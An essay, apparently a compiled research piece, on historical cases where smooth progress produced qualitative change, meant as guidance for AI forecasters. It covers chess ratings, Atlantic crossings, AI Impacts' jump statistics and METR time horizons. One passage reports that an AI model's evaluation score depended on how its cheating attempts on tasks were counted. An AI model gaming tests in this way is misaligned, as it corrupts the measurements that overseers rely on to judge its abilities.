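# When steady progress crosses a qualitative threshold: historical cases for AI forecasters

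## What counts as a qualitative threshold?

Most technologies improve gradually, and people usually go on doing the same things somewhat better or more cheaply. Occasionally an improvement no larger than usual changes what people can do, or who does it. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study such changes because AI systems improve fairly steadily on many tests, and forecasters can't tell from that trend alone whether the next few years will bring more of the same or a qualitative change.

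A field can cross a qualitative threshold with or without a jump in measured performance. The best chess programs gained rating points at a nearly even pace from the mid-1980s onwards, and in that time they went from losing to the world's best players to beating them every time. *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by the research group AI Impacts, found no jump worth ten years of ordinary progress in the Swedish computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018. In protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, measured accuracy jumped in 2020, when Google's DeepMind entered its AlphaFold 2 program in the field's biennial contest. Neither waiting for a jump nor extending the earlier trend would have caught both changes.

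### Jumps in a trend

A *metric* is a number that measures how well systems do a task, such as an error rate, a test score or a chess rating. The *trend* is how the metric's best value changes over time. A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump in the trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate.

That unit comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 historical trends, which gives a worked example. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, five years have actually gone by, and so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols, with v₀ for the old record, v₁ for the new one, r for the earlier yearly gain and t for the years between them:

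D = (v₁ − v₀) / r − t

In this scheme, a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is "moderate" and one of 100 years or more is "large". AI Impacts also marks some as "robust" when it judges that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to fall clearly outside any plausible continuation.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to choose r. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's 1850s steamship, the *Great Eastern*, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Assuming that ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But naval ships of the period followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

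The choice of metric matters as much. In energy released per weight of explosive, nuclear weapons represented a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost. It therefore sorts its metrics by how closely they measure the purpose of the work. A "feature", such as a ship's size, is good to have but far from the whole point. A "performance proxy" roughly measures what the activity is for, and a "value proxy" also accounts for cost. A huge jump in a feature can happen with little change in the value of the whole enterprise.

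A discontinuity is a jump in the trend of a measured quantity. A *threshold* is a level of performance at which the consequences change in kind, whether or not the trend jumps there. There are historical cases with both, with either one alone, and with neither.

Chess up to the mid-2000s combined a smooth trend with a change in kind. Nuclear weapons combined a jump with a change in kind. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong, weight for weight. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size without a change in kind. Its owners never filled the cargo holds, ran it at a loss for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay cable, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. Chess in later years shows a smooth trend with no change in kind. AI Impacts' *Time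 for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the best program at 2,902 points in 2006, already above the best human rating, and at 3,558 in 2020, so a grandmaster could expect to lose to either one.

### Three thresholds and a gate

"Change in kind" has several meanings that forecasters should distinguish. An *overtaking threshold* is the level at which a system beats a fixed rival, usually the best humans. A *use threshold* is the level at which a system is good enough that people can rely on it for a job it could not do before. A *new-ability threshold* is the level at which a system can do a kind of task that weaker versions could not do at all.

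Arithmetic by language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text, is a standard example of a new ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition in which a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research defines such an ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The usual definition adds that nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the smaller models' results. The term "new-ability threshold" leaves out that condition because whether people predicted a change is separate from whether it happened.

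A single technology can cross the three thresholds decades apart. The Wright brothers crossed a new-ability threshold in 1903, when a powered aeroplane first flew, though only for some hundreds of feet. The aeroplane overtook its rival on the Atlantic route, the ocean liner, in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest passenger ship. Ordinary travellers could not rely on an aeroplane to cross until 1939, when Pan American Airways opened a scheduled passenger service by flying boat. A forecaster asked in 1900 when flying machines would "arrive" could have defended any of the three dates.

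The 1919 flight also shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners did not average until around 1909. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to register as a discontinuity. But the shortest crossing requires a nonstop flight of some 1,600 miles, and until aeroplanes had that range, their growing speed did not affect the Atlantic record. Once they did, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record in a single flight, and AI Impacts measures the result as a discontinuity of about 350 years.

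Range was a *gate* here, meaning a second requirement that must be met before progress on the main metric counts. Reliability, cost and safety are often gates too. For ballistic missiles, range and speed were physically linked. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace thinks an observer who had followed rocket speeds, which were rising faster than plane speeds, could have forecast the jump.

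### Scaling and changes of method

Steady progress describes a trend, whatever its cause. One possible cause is *scaling*, which means improving a system by giving essentially the same method more computing power, data or size. A trend can also stay even through several *method changes*, in which one technique replaces another, when each new technique starts at about the level the last one reached.

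Chess programs that use different methods can perform almost equally well. In November 2024, the Swedish ratings had LC0, a neural network, and Stockfish, which relies mainly on searching through enormous numbers of positions, only 4 points apart, according to Adrien (2024) on the news site Techno-Science. Nobody could tell from the rating curve that the two programs worked so differently. In machine translation, new methods replaced old ones. Engineers first built elaborate systems around phrases, then trained neural networks to turn whole sentences into other sentences, and later just adapted a general language model to the job, as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recounts in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). Neural translation made most of the work on phrases obsolete.

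Economists have made a similar distinction for a century. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *The Theory of Economic Development* that growth in the stock of labour and savings matters much less than "employing existing resources in a different way". The new methods usually come from different firms, too: "in general it is not the owner of stage-coaches who builds railways". A forecaster in 1820 who extrapolated the speed record of stage-coaches might have predicted how fast later stage-coaches would go, but not how fast people would travel by rail.

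The effects of more resources and new methods are hard to separate, because cheap resources make new methods worth trying. Statistical translation was a new method, but it became practical only after hardware improved. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed it in 1949, and researchers soon dropped the idea for theoretical reasons. IBM researchers published the company's first statistical translation model nearly forty years later, in 1988. They thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. Steinhardt adds that a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and around $9,000 in 1990.

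"Scaling cannot do X" can mean narrowly that a given method will never do X, whatever resources it gets, or broadly that the field will not reach X if it continues as it has. People often argue for the narrow claim and then conclude the broad one.

Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. After 1957, physicists took the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a superconductor at around that temperature in a ceramic, an unexpected class of material, and a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year. The theory still worked well for the metals and alloys it had been built to explain, but the limit had failed within thirty years as a forecast of how warm a superconductor could get.

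The opposite error can also occur. A system's ability to do X does not show that scaling produced that ability, and people may disagree about what counts as part of the system. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, imagine a more competent successor to o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to search the web and use software tools. Language models at the time were at best mediocre chess players, but this successor would play better than any human by downloading and running a chess engine. Whether scaling would then have produced superhuman chess depends on whether the engine is part of the system. A claim about what scaling can do is hard to test until its author specifies what the system includes.

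### Whether "in kind" means anything

The idea that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality goes back at least to Hegel. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* illustrates it with trees, which make a forest only when enough of them grow together. The example also shows why such a threshold is hard to locate, since nobody can say which tree turned the group into a forest.

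In *Intellect* (reissued in part in 2020), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler says that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, and differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. He calls a difference in kind "superficial" if a difference in degree causes it. Ice, water and steam differ in kind because one can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe steam, but the cause is a difference in how much their molecules move. A "radical" difference in kind would have no such cause. Adler believed that the human intellect was radically different from animal minds, and could not think of another example in nature that he was sure of.

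Every threshold defined above is superficial in Adler's sense, so if one person says that a system changed in kind and another says that it only got better by degrees, both may be right.

In *Identity and "The Difference"*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1968, Judith Economos objected that the definition, taken literally, is far too broad. It implies, for example, that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. A cloud of molecules has a temperature and a single molecule does not, but only because physicists do not define temperature for single molecules. Economos asked whether differences in kind might depend on the model used to describe the subject, and left the question open.

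Later writers have mostly accepted this dependence on description and tried to work with it. For Krakauer and colleagues, something new has emerged when a shorter description, in new terms, predicts a system's behaviour without reference to its parts, as the laws of fluids do without tracking molecules. This need not happen abruptly. Steinhardt likewise uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp ones. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* (2024) argues that life could have originated gradually despite the wide gap between living and non-living things today, if the intermediate forms have since disappeared. In chess, too, the importance of a change depends on how it is described. Stronger engines after 2006 made no difference to the people losing to them, but in 2019 commentators saw the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's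 self-taught program, in the play of the world champion, Magnus Carlsen. The extra strength may well have mattered to people who learn from engines.

Kapoor and Narayanan object more specifically to the belief that AI has a capability threshold beyond which sudden effects on the world follow. The threshold they have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work. They argue that the atomic bomb made sense as a milestone because everyone could see it had gone off and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Definitions of AGI based on test scores reward systems for passing tests, while those based on economic effects describe the state of the world, including its laws and habits, more than the machine. They also expect useful automation to reach different sectors and jobs at very different times.

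The argument is strong against a single threshold for all work. It is much weaker against a use threshold for a named job, and if it is right about the spread of dates, that is a reason to forecast job by job. It is also a reason for caution about every use threshold, because whether people can rely on a system depends partly on what surrounds it, so the threshold can move even if the system stays the same.

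The practical answer is to fix the description before the event. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly advises anyone who predicts a phase change to be as specific as possible about which milestone will set it off, and why. The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on its wording. The cable opened in 1858, when the fastest ships took over a week to cross, and carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, Grace calculates, anything longer than about 1,400 words would have gone faster by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and a lasting one followed in 1866. Suppose three people had made forecasts in 1857. "A short message will cross the Atlantic within a day" would have come true the next year. "Merchants will be able to send a short message whenever they need to" would not have come true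 until 1866. "The cable will carry a long report faster than a steamer" would have been wrong about the 1858 cable.

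## How can smooth improvement produce a sudden change, and how often do trends jump?

A metric can rise steadily while something that depends on it changes within a few years. The dependence often follows an S-shaped curve, so progress has little visible effect at the bottom, a large effect in the middle, and little again at the top. The change looks more sudden when the middle is steeper or the metric moves through it faster. A forecaster can sometimes work out both the steepness and the speed beforehand.

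### Overtaking a rival

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If one player leads by d points, that player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, equally rated players are each expected to score 50%, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score 91%. To go from scoring 10% against a fixed rival to scoring 90%, a player has to climb from about 382 points behind to the same distance ahead, a gain of roughly 763 points. At 50 points a year, that takes about 15 years.

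Fifteen years is not sudden, but people mostly want to know who would win a match, and that can change much faster. In a match of 101 games without draws, a program that is 50 points behind its rival has a 43% chance of winning each game and about a 7% chance of winning the match. Two years later it is 50 points ahead, and those chances are 57% and about 93%. The change is smaller in a shorter match. Over 11 games, the same improvement raises the program's chance of winning from about 31% to 69%.

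The change is also quick only when the program is compared with a single rival. A program that gains 50 rating points a year takes twenty years to go from the level of a good club player (1,800) to that of a world champion (2,800), so club players would date the overtaking twenty years earlier than the champion would.

### Long chains of steps

Many jobs consist of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures at different steps are independent of each other, then a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Small differences in p have large effects when n is large:

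| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps | Chain that succeeds half the time | Chain that succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

When a system's accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point and seems to have almost no room left to grow. Yet the system goes from almost never finishing a 500-step job to finishing more often than not. The number of steps it can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so that number doubles whenever the error rate halves. If the error rate falls by the same fraction every year, the length of job the system can do grows exponentially. The same arithmetic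 applies to language models on exams that give credit for a long answer only if every character is right.

The last column of the table matters most for a use threshold. A system that can complete 693 steps in a row half the time can complete only ten in a row 99% of the time.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues made the argument about single steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To test how well language models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, they gave the models the plan and the facts and asked them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single step.

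### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. The human time indicates how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes to do it. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

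To estimate a horizon, METR runs an agent on its tasks and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve for system j on a task of length t is

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βⱼ log₂ t

This is the Elo curve, with the system's ability replacing one player's rating and the logarithm of the task's length replacing the other's. METR's tasks have to be pieces of work that can't be split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a mistake in one problem doesn't affect the next.

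The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a still simpler model could account for METR's results. In this constant-hazard model, a system has the same small risk of making a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a person. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). A system with a horizon of eight hours would succeed on a quarter of 16-hour tasks, 80% of tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks of about seven minutes.

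*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that went out of date in under two months. In January 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to tell the strongest systems apart.

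Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted them as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

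In November, METR published an extended test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

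The growth rate of METR's time horizons is a more reliable guide than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the 2019–2025 pace, that would shift the date of a predicted crossing by seven or eight months.

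Moving from tests to ordinary work could shift it by much more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. A factor of 133 is seven doublings, or about four years at the earlier pace. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a broader index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. But METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and even a gap a tenth as large would matter to anyone forecasting a use threshold.

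### Where independence fails

The chain formula assumes that every step carries its own separate risk, but in METR's data failures cluster by task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under a constant hazard, its chance of success on any of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. METR normally runs each task six times, and at those odds six straight successes would occur on fewer than 7% of tasks, as would six straight failures. Much of what looks like bad luck along the chain therefore depends on which tasks the system can do. Retrying helps much less than the formula implies on tasks the system always fails.

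The risk of failure per minute of human time also varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though a constant risk per minute would make a 30-minute task fifteen times as risky as a 2-minute one. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty barely changes with length, a modest, steady gain in ability can produce a rapid rise on the horizon chart.

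An error can also make later errors more likely, in which case a long chain is less likely to succeed than pⁿ suggests. Sinha and colleagues found that language models' accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their input contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did.

An agent that can correct its mistakes, however, can still finish the job after a wrong step, as when it runs its program, sees it crash and repairs the fault. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, steps that are 99% reliable behave like steps that are 99.9% reliable, and the agent can complete chains ten times as long without getting better at any single step. Programming offers many chances to notice mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents have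 more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills that single steps require, so better checking could produce sudden gains.

### Gates

Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic, so the 1919 flight added years of progress to the crossing speed record at once. In AI Impacts' series for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic, the steamship *Oregon* averaged 18.6 knots in 1884, and the converted bomber used in the 1919 flight averaged 106 knots.

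In 1910, someone looking only at the record for Atlantic crossings would have seen eighty years of slightly faster ships. Forecasting the jump in crossing speed that aeroplanes brought required following two narrower trends, the range of aeroplanes and their speed. Extending the range trend to about 1,600 miles, the length of the shortest crossing, gives an approximate date. Comparing the projected speed of aeroplanes at that date with the speed of ships gives the size of the jump.

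The jump in speed from missiles was even easier to predict. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that coasts over a distance R covers the ground at an average speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Crossing the Atlantic requires about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' payload series in 1945, the Lockheed Constellation, flew at 288 knots. A forecaster could have known, without extrapolating any trend, that the first missile to cross an ocean would be about twenty times as fast as the aeroplane. Only the date was uncertain, and the trend in rocket range was evidence about that. The German V-2 of the 1940s flew about 200 miles. Eight times that range required about 2.8 times the speed, since range grows with the square of speed. The Soviet R-7 passed its first successful test in August 1957 at around 10,000 knots, and AI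 Impacts counts it as a jump of about 500 years.

Grace describes a similar case in the record for altitude. In 1957 small pellets reached 864,000 kilometres, about 35 years ahead of the overall trend. They would have been less surprising to someone extrapolating from liquid-fuelled rockets alone. In each case a narrow, fast-growing trend overtook the slower one that held the record, and the record rose faster from then on.

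This method has limits. The range needed for an Atlantic flight was fixed, but the date also depended on a prize and a war. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large sum for the first crossing, the First World War suspended the contest, and several teams prepared to fly as soon as it resumed. Lack of money, more than engineering, accounted for most of the eight years between the failure of the first telegraph cable and the second cable. A forecaster also has to know which narrow trend to follow, and sometimes none exists. A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was no series of small nuclear explosions to extrapolate from. Grace adds that physicists seem to have understood the possibility only when a huge effort to build a bomb was already worthwhile.

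### Choosing between alternatives

When people choose between two ways of getting the same thing, a small advantage can move most of them. Suppose a new service does the same job as an old one, and some buyers would pay a little extra for it while others would need a discount to switch. Suppose also that these preferences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5% of the price. The new service then has about 2% of buyers when it costs 10% more than the old one, and about 98% when it costs 10% less. If its relative cost falls at a constant rate of five percentage points a year, nearly the whole market switches in four years.

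The speed depends on how alike the buyers are. With a standard deviation of 20% instead of 5%, the same move takes 16 years. Buyers also differ in their equipment, contracts and habits, which is one reason real changeovers can be slow. Grace reports that people went on using other methods of removing seeds from cotton for at least sixty years after Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, despite the machine's reputation for transforming its industry.

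Penicillin shows that a new technology's advantage can lie outside the main metric. For syphilis patients who took their treatment, it was apparently not much more effective than the previous drug, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people would accept treatment. Even so, AI Impacts found no jump worth ten or more years of progress in American syphilis cases or deaths, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used.

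### How often trends jump

All these mechanisms can produce a sudden change while the underlying trend stays smooth, although a gate can cause a jump in a broader record when it opens. AI Impacts has collected the most data on how often trends themselves jump. Its researchers looked for technologies that might have progressed abruptly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each technology, they chose metrics with usable historical data and checked every new data point for a discontinuity. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

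Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve, or 32%, contained at least one that was both large (a century or more) and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun, the 1919 flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the ceramic superconductor of 1987.

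The list includes the Pyramid of Djoser, which reached 62.5 metres after the tallest structures had taken some seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen. It also includes the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War. The gun fired about 25 miles into the air, while the previous record that AI Impacts knows of was around one mile. But it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a weapon had been feasible for some time and that nobody had wanted one. Some jumps in a record may therefore reflect changes in demand more than advances in technology.

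Trends in "product features", such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more each, against 0.7 for all other metrics. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product did its job had a jump of a century or more. AI forecasters mostly watch metrics of this kind, though six trends is a small sample. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, and neither had a jump of even ten years.

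AI Impacts reports that, on average, a trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1% of years, or about 1% per decade if all years are treated alike. Yet these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 0.1% figure is the relevant one for estimating whether a given metric will jump next year. If a forecaster already expects the metric to reach some distant level, 14% is the better starting point for estimating whether it will pass that level in a jump.

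The yearly figure depends on how one averages. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.02% instead of 0.1%, largely because a few trends begin with thousands of years of poor data. Most of the jumps came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better. Within that period, AI Impacts saw no obvious increase in the rate of jumps.

A jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and annual gains in the record went from 16 miles an hour to 129.

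Part of this link follows from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, that record represents twenty years of progress at the old rate and counts as a discontinuity of 18 years. Sparse data can thus make faster progress look like a sudden jump. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. Fast progress also does not always last. After the five great pyramids, which took about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

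AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its 32% cannot be taken as the rate for technologies in general. The group describes the figure as at best an upper bound, though it studied some trends over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps in them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove the bias by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list compiled for another purpose. Sempere read about each and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not.

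Sempere thought 12 of the 50 looked "big" and guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump. That leaves four in 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to 10%. The guess of one third has a little support, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50, seven of which Sempere considered plausibly big, and had found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere judged whole technologies, mostly from encyclopedia articles, while AI Impacts measured particular trends, so the 10% and the 32% are estimates of slightly different things.

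For technologies that do jump, Sempere found an average wait of 88 years before the jump, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever came later. That is roughly a 1% chance per year. Multiplying it by the 10% of technologies that ever jump gives 0.1% a year. This equals AI Impacts' average, but the match may be luck because the two calculations handle early history very differently. For AI, Sempere raised the lifetime chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, with an annual chance of about 2% if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. Sempere described the adjustment as a forecaster's judgement without a principled derivation.

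## Why did chess engines overtake people without a jump in their ratings?

Chess programs, or engines, took about half a century to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the world champion, then kept improving at nearly the same rate. Building a better engine doesn't become easier or harder at the best human rating, so there was no reason to expect progress to speed up or slow down there.

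### The record

| Year | Leading program | Rating | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish 11 | 3,558 | 47 |
| End of 2023 | Lc0 0.29 | 3,586 | 8 |

The first figure is uncertain because AI Impacts took it from a chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) and could find no source for it. The others come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ran thousands of games between programs on standard hardware.

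Progress before 1984 looks slow mostly because the Swedish list started with machines that people could buy, and research machines were far stronger. Two research machines, Belle and Cray Blitz, had earned provisional ratings above 2,200 by the early 1980s, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. Going from 800 in 1957 to 2,200 in 1983 averages 54 points a year, similar to the later pace.

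The one visible jump came in 2008, when the top rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238. At the earlier rate, that 303-point gain would have taken a little over five years instead of one, so AI Impacts counts it as a four-year discontinuity. The testers had moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at the same time. The top rating also rose by roughly 120 points more on this Swedish list than on rival lists, whose testers had not changed their hardware. Roughly two fifths of the jump therefore came from the testers' new computer. The top rating then barely moved for five years.

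Ratings at the top of the SSDF list also flattened after 2020. In the final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin 2023), the top four programs were within 17 points of each other, with margins of error of 30 to 50 points. Most of them were still running on the processor that the testers had adopted in 2017. Draws also limit how far ratings can rise. Regan points out that if an engine can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated far above it. An engine that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would score 25%, and the Elo formula would rate the perfect player only 191 points higher.

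The most recent ratings use a different scale from the Swedish series, so they can't be added to the end of it. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between versions of Stockfish, rated the current release, Stockfish 19, at 3,905 on 5 December 2026. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, arguing that realistic human ratings for engines no longer exist. Ratings also differ between current lists. Stockfish 18 has 3,875 points in Pohl's test, but Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3,829 in one variant of chess and 4,093 in another. Gains within one scale are more meaningful, and in Pohl's matches Stockfish improved by 94 points between the releases of June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 points a year on the same hardware.

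### How engines got stronger

An engine lists the legal moves in a position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. The engine scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Traditionally, engines calculated the score by adding up piece values (100 for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, and 850 to 1,000 for a queen), with adjustments for factors such as king safety.

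A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so examining every move multiplies the work by that much for each extra ply. Alpha-beta search reduces the work by dropping a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. Regan puts the resulting multiplier at about 6. Later engines also search unpromising moves less deeply and check whether a side would still be winning if it skipped its turn, which brings the multiplier below 2. An engine that can examine 60 million positions gets 10 plies deep with a multiplier of 6 and nearly 26 with a multiplier of 2. Unlike alpha-beta, the later shortcuts can make an engine miss good moves.

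Faster hardware accounted for much of the remaining improvement. Moravec attributes the climb to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better scoring and "especially" a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings, so if search alone had accounted for the rise from 800 to 2,700, each doubling would have added about 80 points.

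Hardware and software both clearly mattered, but any precise split between them is guesswork. The statistician Jeff Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, used the Swedish list to estimate that hardware added about 40 rating points a year and software about 30. Regan mentions a 2014 test in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times as fast.

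Neural networks were the biggest change of method, but they hardly affected the Swedish ratings. The self-taught AlphaZero seems to have had a rating just below 3,500 in 2017, when the Swedish leader had 3,406. That gap equals at most two years of ordinary progress. In 2020 Stockfish 12 began to score positions with a small neural network. On the final Swedish list it is 18 points above Stockfish 11, well within the margin of error. One likely reason the gains were small is that programmers had spent decades tuning the older engines, so a new method had to be very good before it could compete.

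### Forecasts of the crossing

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Programs at the time played like beginners, so they would have had to gain about 190 rating points a year, but they actually gained about 54.

David Levy, an International Master, took the other side, betting $1,000 in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet by defeating a program named Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. *Chess and Informatics* notes that the program took one game, the first that any computer won from a master. A line rising 54 points a year from 1957 would have put the best program at about 1,930 in 1978, when Levy was rated 2,380. Nobody had enough data to draw that line in 1968. It passes Levy's rating in 1986, and in 1989 a machine called Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

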